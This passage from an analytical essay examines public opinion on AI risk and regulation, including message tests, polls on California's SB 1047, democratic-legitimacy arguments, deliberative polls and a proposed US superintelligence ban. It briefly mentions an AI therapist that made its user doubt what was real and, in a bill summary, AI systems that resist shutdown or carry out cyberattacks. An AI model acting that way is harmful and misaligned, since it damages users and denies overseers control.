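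Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". In their detailed results, it was worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about an attack with weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about two present-day harms, inequality and mental health, so the test also doesn't show that people are unmoved by catastrophe in general. A concrete danger seems to be more persuasive than an abstract one, whatever its scale. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message can also matter a great deal. The mental health theme would have scored about zero without one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, which lowered the theme's score.

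Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act, but they measured which messages people found compelling. Respondents could only compare messages with each other, so one theme had to rank first even if none would have led anyone to sign a petition. The focus groups give a reason to doubt that compelling messages lead to action, because participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

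AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports a study in which researchers in Munich and Vienna found that people who see AI as destroying jobs become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in debates about future technology. The researchers describe the link as causal. If they are right, warnings about job losses, the theme that scored best in the message test, could leave people more worried and less politically active.

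### A worried audience at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They published the answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

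About 180 people attended the event, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third gave a higher answer after the event, 7% gave a lower one, and the rest gave the same answer. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
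| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The arguments may have persuaded people who hadn't heard them before, but there was no control group, so we can't tell how the same people would have answered after an hour of talk about something else. Some may have wanted to please the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Others may have changed their answers because the second survey gave them another chance to think about a hard question. In addition, 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if the people Soares annoyed were the most likely to leave early, the matched sample exaggerates how persuasive the talk was.

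This audience was not typical, and a control group would not have fixed that. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. Two years of AI progress could explain part of that difference, but the audience was also self-selected, having chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title.

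The first survey also suggests that people who were already worried were more likely to attend. Those who had heard little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as the self-described experts did, so something else must have worried them enough to come, such as the news, a general distrust of technology, or the talk's title. The data are consistent with two possibilities for a random sample of Bostonians paid to attend the same talk: they might have raised their estimates more than this audience did, because they had more room to do so, or they might have dismissed the talk.

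### One session and months of use

Two surveys of workers disagreed about whether AI users worry more about their jobs than non-users do, and a brief session in the ChatGPT experiment reproduced neither gap. In EIG's survey, AI users were roughly half as likely as non-users to see a threat to their own career. If half an hour of use had that effect, the share of participants who expected a machine to replace them would have fallen from 19% to about 10%. Hartley and colleagues found the opposite, with users putting their chance of losing their job to AI about 40% higher than non-users did. An equivalent rise would have taken the experiment's figure from 19% to about 27%. Both figures are outside the experiment's range, but the comparison is rough because the questions and countries differ.

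That makes selection a more likely explanation for EIG's gap in fear for people's own careers, though months of use could still calm people in a way that half an hour doesn't. Using ChatGPT did change general attitudes, making people 7.5 points more likely to say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. EIG's question about jobs also asked for an overall verdict, and users and non-users differed by 31 points on it. If the experimental effect carried over in full, use would explain about a quarter of that gap.

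The experiment provides much less evidence about learning by doing, the explanation that Hartley and colleagues favour. Even if use caused the entire link they found between hours of use and fear (3.2 points for every ten hours a week), half an hour would add only about 0.16 points, which an experiment with 1,041 people is far too small to detect. The researchers also set the tasks rather than taking them from participants' jobs, so a nurse or an accountant learned nothing about whether ChatGPT could do their job.

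A favourable first impression of AI doesn't stop people from worrying about it later. From surveys of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, who are keen users of AI, tend to be highly educated and are acutely worried about its risks. They chose to highlight this group from twenty partly because of its concern about AI, so the finding shows that keen use and acute worry can occur together, but not how often they do.

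The largest effect in the ChatGPT experiment, the fall in the share of people who saw a threat to humanity, can't be compared with the surveys of workers, because those surveys didn't ask about extinction. The effect also reflects when it was measured. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) points out that ChatGPT was still new in mid-2023 and that people may come to fear more for their own jobs as AI grows more powerful and companies use it more widely. Fear of catastrophe could grow too. Using a chatbot to improve an email may make warnings about AI seem far-fetched, but the same person could find them more believable after seeing a system do a week's work unsupervised.

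## Democratic legitimacy: whose worries should safety policy follow?

Governments are making rules for AI while people's worries about it are still changing, and those worries depend partly on how close a person is to the technology. A rule has democratic legitimacy if the people who must live with it, including those who would have chosen differently, have good reason to accept it. Builders, office workers and rural residents want fairly similar rules for the most powerful systems. If they wanted opposite rules, lawmakers would have to decide whose worries counted most.

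### Support for rules by place, occupation and education

In Carnegie's survey of Californians, 53% strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and 3% strongly disagreed. Klaus and colleagues found fairly similar answers in every region, although Bay Area residents use AI at work more than other Californians do. Across the state, 77% agreed (57% strongly) that the government should make companies test their most advanced systems and explain how they will prevent harm.

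Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports a similar result from a Republican-held district in southern California, where a majority opposed attempts by their congressman, Jay Obernolte, to weaken protections against catastrophic risk. The group that commissioned the poll campaigns against those attempts, so its result is weaker evidence than Carnegie's.

The table compares groups by occupation, education and use of AI.

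| Proposal | First group (%) | Second group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Tech workers: 64 for, 17 against | Everyone else: 58 for, 20 against |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Graduates: 63 for, 19 against | Non-graduates: 56 for, 20 against |
| Safety standards led by government, not companies, US, June 2026 | Graduates: 68 for, 21 against | Non-graduates: 58 for, 26 against |
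| Protection for AI whistleblowers, US, June 2026 | Graduates: 78 for, 10 against | Non-graduates: 64 for, 16 against |
| Amount of AI regulation so far, US, June–July 2026 | Heavy AI users: 63 too little, 6 too much | Non-users: 71 too little, 13 too much |

Every group in the table favours more rules by a wide margin. In the last row, from Annenberg, the 8-point gap between heavy users and non-users in support for more regulation could be chance. The gap between parties is larger, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying government has done too little.

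SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of advanced AI to run safety tests and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. AI Policy Institute (2024) found that 71% of tech workers supported a new state division to oversee developers, compared with 51% of everyone else and 53% of the whole sample. It doesn't report how many tech workers it interviewed, but they were 20 points more supportive than everyone else and raised the total by 2 points, which suggests that they made up roughly a tenth of the sample (2/20), or around 100 people.

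The margin of error for the whole sample was 5.2 points. For tech workers, who made up a tenth of the sample, it is √10 times as wide, or about 16 points, so the 6-point gap between them and everyone else on the bill is uninformative. But tech workers supported the bill by 47 points, which is much too large to be chance. This still doesn't show what people who build AI think, because "works in tech" also covers web designers and people who sell phones.

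Local politicians come from all kinds of places, and they favour regulation too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved. Most of these officials' worries were about present-day harms, such as more surveillance, which 83% expected, and more misinformation, which 69% expected. Rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair had 72% support, slightly less than stricter data privacy rules (80%) or retraining (76%).

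### How wording changed the result on SB 1047

AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 59% of Californian voters supported the bill in July 2024 and 20% opposed it. A month later, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported 28% in favour and 46% against.

The difference comes mainly from what respondents read first. The August poll told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. It then described SB 1047 as a law that could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and added that such laws might drive companies and jobs away. It gave no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety tests or catastrophic harm.

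Rosenblatt's memo also says that voters were very concerned about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs, but none of the five questions it prints measured that concern. The memo names the polling firm, Bold Decision, but not who paid for the poll. Later that month, Garrison Lovely's *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (2024) accused the industry of using a push poll (one designed to change opinions instead of measuring them), probably referring to this poll.

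The AI Policy Institute has an interest in the result too, because it was founded to press politicians for stronger rules. The July question in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included arguments from both sides. But it also described the bill as punishing developers who cause a catastrophe without having taken precautions, and few people would defend such developers.

A September poll is more reliable because the AI Policy Institute wrote it with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of SB1047. Its question described a new state board, audits and lawsuits by the attorney general, and included the objection that the bill could concentrate power by harming open-source AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

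| Poll (2024) | Arguments shown | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Both sides | 59 | 20 |
| Bold Decision, August | Against only | 28 | 46 |
| AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball, September | Both sides | 62 | 25 |

Supporters of the bill also published the highest figures. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) announced a poll that one of the bill's co-sponsors commissioned. The jointly written poll is the best guide to opinion at the time, and it suggests a clear majority of voters favoured the bill. Support varied by up to 34 points with the wording of the question, and by 6 or 7 points with respondents' occupation and education.

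### Who sets the agenda

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate about AI, and that its focus on extreme promises and threats may alienate the public and discourage people from taking part. By this argument, policy on catastrophic risk reflects the worries of a small, highly educated group, many of whom live near San Francisco.

Most people outside this group also want safety rules. Non-graduates, Republicans and people who never use AI all favour more regulation. Even if the idea of mandatory testing came from a few specialists, that doesn't make it illegitimate, just as vaccines are legitimate even though few people understand immunology.

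This reply only goes so far, because respondents can only react to the proposals that a pollster shows them. An advocacy group that asks only about catastrophic risk may find majority support for every proposal and never learn that people would rather have talked about fraud. Surveys that cover several kinds of rule are more informative. In Carnegie's survey, 83% of Californians wanted companies to tell people what personal information an automated system uses to make important decisions about them. Support was 79% for protecting whistleblowers, 77% for safety tests and 69% for protecting workers from displacement. People seem to want rules for both catastrophic risk and present-day harms, so a government that dealt only with catastrophic risk would neglect much of what they asked for.

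Support for safety rules also differs by race. In the July 2024 poll on SB 1047, 61% of white and 43% of Black Californians supported the bill. A year later, 62% of white and 43% of Black Californians strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's national poll of June 2026, 76% of white and 57% of Black voters supported a bill requiring safety tests.

The gap was 18 or 19 points in all three polls, so it is unlikely to be chance. Far more Black respondents supported both bills than opposed them, and in 2024, 36% were unsure, compared with 19% of white respondents. But on shared international safety standards, Black voters split 38% to 37%. The polls don't show why, but lawmakers could find out by asking Black voters. Some may distrust the governments that would enforce the rules, or think the rules address the wrong dangers.

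### Broad support that few people act on

Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, so critics can reasonably call support for safety rules shallow. The 2024 polls on SB 1047 support this view. When the AI Policy Institute asked Californians how a state representative's support for the bill would affect their vote, 47% said it would make no difference.

Support also fell when the September poll gave people more to consider. The bill led by 37 points at first (62% to 25%), by 26 points when respondents chose between longer arguments from each side (54% to 28%), and by 15 points when they read which politicians, scientists and companies were on each side (48% to 33%). The questions differed, so the decline doesn't precisely measure persuasion, but a well-funded campaign against the bill could probably have reduced its lead.

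However, people can support a policy without making it a priority. Hardly anyone wants to abolish food inspection, though few rank it among their top issues. Of the Californians sampled, 38% were more likely to back a representative who supported the bill and 16% were less likely to. Political scientists call this kind of opinion a permissive consensus, in which voters let officials act but don't demand it. A government can therefore legitimately pass safety rules, but it may also be able to drop them without losing many votes.

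People's views on AI also seem to be more than guesses made up on the spot. Among people who took both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys, the correlation between their two answers on AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where random guessing would give about 0. Their answers on how often they used AI were about as consistent, with a correlation of 0.66, although some of them had probably changed how much they used it between the surveys.

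Present-day harms may make voters pay more attention to AI. According to Common Dreams, William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan in August 2026 partly by appealing to fears about data centres. He wants to pause data centre construction and the development of AI models. A voter who supports him because of electricity bills would also be voting for a pause on new models, even if they had never thought about extinction. Politicians often combine issues in this way, so the result of such an election is weak evidence of public worry over catastrophic risk.

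### Expertise and authority

Some people think AI policy should follow the experts because they know more. The philosopher David Estlund called this kind of argument the expert/boss fallacy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). A doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't give the doctor a right to decide your meals. Estlund argues that to justify political power over people, we need reasons that all of them could reasonably accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

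Decisions about catastrophic risk also depend on values as well as facts. Suppose that building a new system would bring a benefit worth B if it goes well and a loss worth L if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability p. If we judge by average outcomes, building it is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, or L/B < (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is 99 when p is 1% and 9 when p is 10%. AI researchers can help to estimate p, but they have no special insight into L/B, which is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good the medicines and wealth would be. Someone who puts this ratio at 1,000 should refuse at either probability, and someone who puts it at 5 should accept at either. Whether p is 1% or 10% changes the decision only for people whose ratio is between 9 and 99.

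Experts also disagree, with estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranging from near zero to very high. This weakens the case for deferring to them, because a government would first have to decide which experts to believe. Those who work for AI companies have a financial interest in safety policy, which is a reason to treat their advice with caution even when they are honest.

Defenders of expertise can answer that people can't apply their values properly if they misunderstand the facts. Across the 2022 and 2023 surveys of local officials, 52% didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% did. But a democracy can use experts without handing them the decision. Legislators already let specialists judge whether a drug is safe enough to sell, under a standard that legislators set and can change. In a June 2026 survey question that compared AI safety reviews to drug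 reviews, 68% of American voters wanted formal safety reviews of the most advanced AI models, while 20% preferred to rely mostly on companies' own tests. Support for formal reviews was similar among graduates (72%) and non-graduates (65%).

### Who is affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what the decision turns out to be, so we can't use the outcome to choose the voters. If a town is choosing between two sites for a data centre, people near both sites have to vote, although only one group will live beside it. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone who might be affected, which for many decisions means nearly everyone in the world.

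That conclusion fits human extinction well, though it seems extravagant for most policies. Because extinction caused by AI would kill everyone, nobody gains a special claim to decide how much of this risk is acceptable by living near AI companies, working for one or being American. California has less than 0.5% of the world's population, yet in September 2025 it adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a law on the most advanced AI systems, and those systems could affect everyone.

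A world electorate isn't practical, and Goodin considered alternatives such as compensating outsiders for harm. Nobody would be left to compensate after extinction, so prevention matters more. Governments that host AI companies have a duty to consider people who can't vote for them, and international agreements are one way to do this.

The principle gives some people a stronger claim than others over present-day harms. A warehouse worker whose job AI could do has more at stake in a retraining programme than a retired judge does. People beside a data centre have more at stake in its noise and water use than people a hundred miles away. One version of the principle gives people influence in proportion to their stake, which would justify local votes on data centres and consulting workers about automation.

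The demands of people living near data centres may also be easier to meet than a vote for or against suggests. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% of voters would ban a data centre in their community if the alternative was one with no rules specific to AI. If the alternative was a data centre with required safeguards, 38% would ban it and 47% would allow it.

Rules to prevent a catastrophe also affect people unequally, even if the catastrophe would affect everyone equally. A ban on powerful AI could put engineers out of work and delay treatments for people who are ill. Both groups can fairly ask to be heard about those losses. But an engineer's stake in their livelihood doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

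### Risk without consent

When a company develops a system that could cause a catastrophe, it exposes everyone to that risk, and almost nobody has agreed to it. The absence of rules is therefore not neutral, though people who oppose new rules often treat it that way. Some of the people doing this work say the danger is serious. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the risk from current models is low. According to Common Dreams, he also put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%.

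Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would be too strict. Each car slightly endangers people who never agreed to it, so if one refusal were enough to forbid a risk, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker test, under which a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Driving can pass this test because most people both create the risk and benefit from being able to travel.

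It is less clear that AI passes this test. A few companies create the risk and everyone bears it, and about half of American workers expect the benefits to go mostly to owners and executives. The companies could reply that everyone would gain from better medicine and cheaper goods. If so, the question becomes how the gains are shared, and a government could make the risk fairer by spreading the gains as well as by reducing the danger.

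Safety rules also impose losses on people who didn't consent to them. If a pause delays a cure by two years, people the cure would have saved will die. Both building and pausing therefore need to be justified. Because a society can resume building after an unnecessary pause but can't recover from extinction, there is a strong reason to demand evidence of safety before building the most dangerous systems. This difference doesn't show how much evidence is enough, or justify delaying systems whose worst failures would be limited.

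### What deliberation changes

Ordinary polls record what people think when they have had little time to consider a question. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys but doesn't take part in the discussions. Citizens' assemblies are usually smaller, meet for longer and write joint recommendations.

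One deliberative poll on AI, held in October 2023, concerned how chatbots should behave.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of online discussion among 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 more in control groups. Participants considered 38 proposals, including one on whether people should be able to use chatbots for romantic relationships.

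Before the discussions, American chatbot users were 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they liked, including for romance. Afterwards, the gaps generally narrowed slightly as the two groups moved closer together. In Brazil, however, the gap widened on whether chatbots may be offensive if users know in advance, mostly because non-users turned against the idea.

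Differences by education mostly stayed the same. The widest American gap was between people with only a primary education and everyone else, but only about 11 of the 393 American participants (under 3%) had only a primary education. The forum therefore provides very little evidence about whether discussion brings the least educated closer to others.

Participants also became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% among Americans and from 66% to 75% among Spaniards. More people in both countries also agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page summarises another experiment with a control group, in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them. Learning about a particular use may reassure people, but neither study asked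 about catastrophic risk.

Deliberation can't fully correct for unequal exposure to AI if people with more exposure are more likely to take part. In Chang and colleagues' forum, 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. In Britain that spring, only 16% of the people YouGov asked had a ChatGPT account. The countries and questions differ, but the forum probably attracted unusually many users. The researchers weighted the results by traits such as age, sex and education, but not by use of AI. The event also led some non-users to try a chatbot, raising the share of Americans who had done so to 71% by the end.

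Organisers also decide what participants discuss. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum, and the topic was how chatbots should treat their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum, with partners including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event on a Colorado law about automated decisions in areas such as work, housing and health care. All three events started from the premise that companies would keep building AI.

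A deliberative poll on catastrophic risk would have to ask whether companies should build more powerful systems at all, and someone other than an AI company should pay for it. The organisers could also recruit fixed numbers of daily users, non-users, people in highly exposed jobs and people who live near data centres, then mix them in each small group. Including the rest of the world would be harder. The Collective Intelligence Project gathered views from 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, and says the results aren't nationally representative.

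### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, raises all these issues. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules and review procedures. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

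The bill appears popular. Common Dreams reports that in a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes a similar alliance over data centres, which both Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon oppose.

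It is hard to tell from the 68% how many people want a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, about three times as many voters chose compulsory safety measures as chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems. The bill may still be popular, because it combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause and safety reviews for other AI. Someone who prefers safety measures to a ban might support the reviews and the pause but not the permanent ban. Pollsters could find out by asking about each part separately and offering the main alternative each time.

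In the June poll, non-graduates were almost twice as likely as graduates to choose the ban over safety measures, which is also evidence against the idea that it is mainly the educated elite who want bans. If lawmakers drop the bill in favour of milder rules, they will be closer to what the majority in that poll preferred, but also closer to what graduates preferred.

Under the bill, a board of AI specialists would advise the agency, which would enforce limits set by Congress. This advisory role for experts is consistent with Estlund's argument. However, the agency would have wide discretion, because the ban also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities. On a broad reading, this might include systems people already use, which voters who pictured something from the distant future may not have intended to ban.

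Since everyone would bear the risk of superintelligence, the all-affected principle supports the bill's aim of seeking international agreements. American opinion on such agreements depends on the question asked. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and a similar share of Republicans opposed it. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of shared international safety standards, 26% against and 19% unsure.

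People whose main worry is a present-day harm would get less from the bill. Its official summary mentions systems that resist shutdown or carry out cyberattacks, but not lost jobs, bias or electricity costs. One law doesn't have to solve every problem, so this isn't a reason to reject the bill. But if lawmakers passed it and did nothing else, they would be ignoring the harms that Americans say worry them most.

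The main argument against the bill, made by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), is that it would sacrifice real benefits for Americans and give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. If Chinese companies built superintelligence anyway, Americans would lose those benefits and still face much of the danger. Experts can help with the factual question of whether international agreements would prevent this, but how much delay to accept for a lower risk of extinction is a question for voters.

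Voters would also need to know how long the pause might last. According to the summary, it would end once the agency was running and had set its rules, and no deadline is mentioned. If a future government left the agency without staff, a pause that people had supported as temporary would continue indefinitely unless Congress voted to end it.
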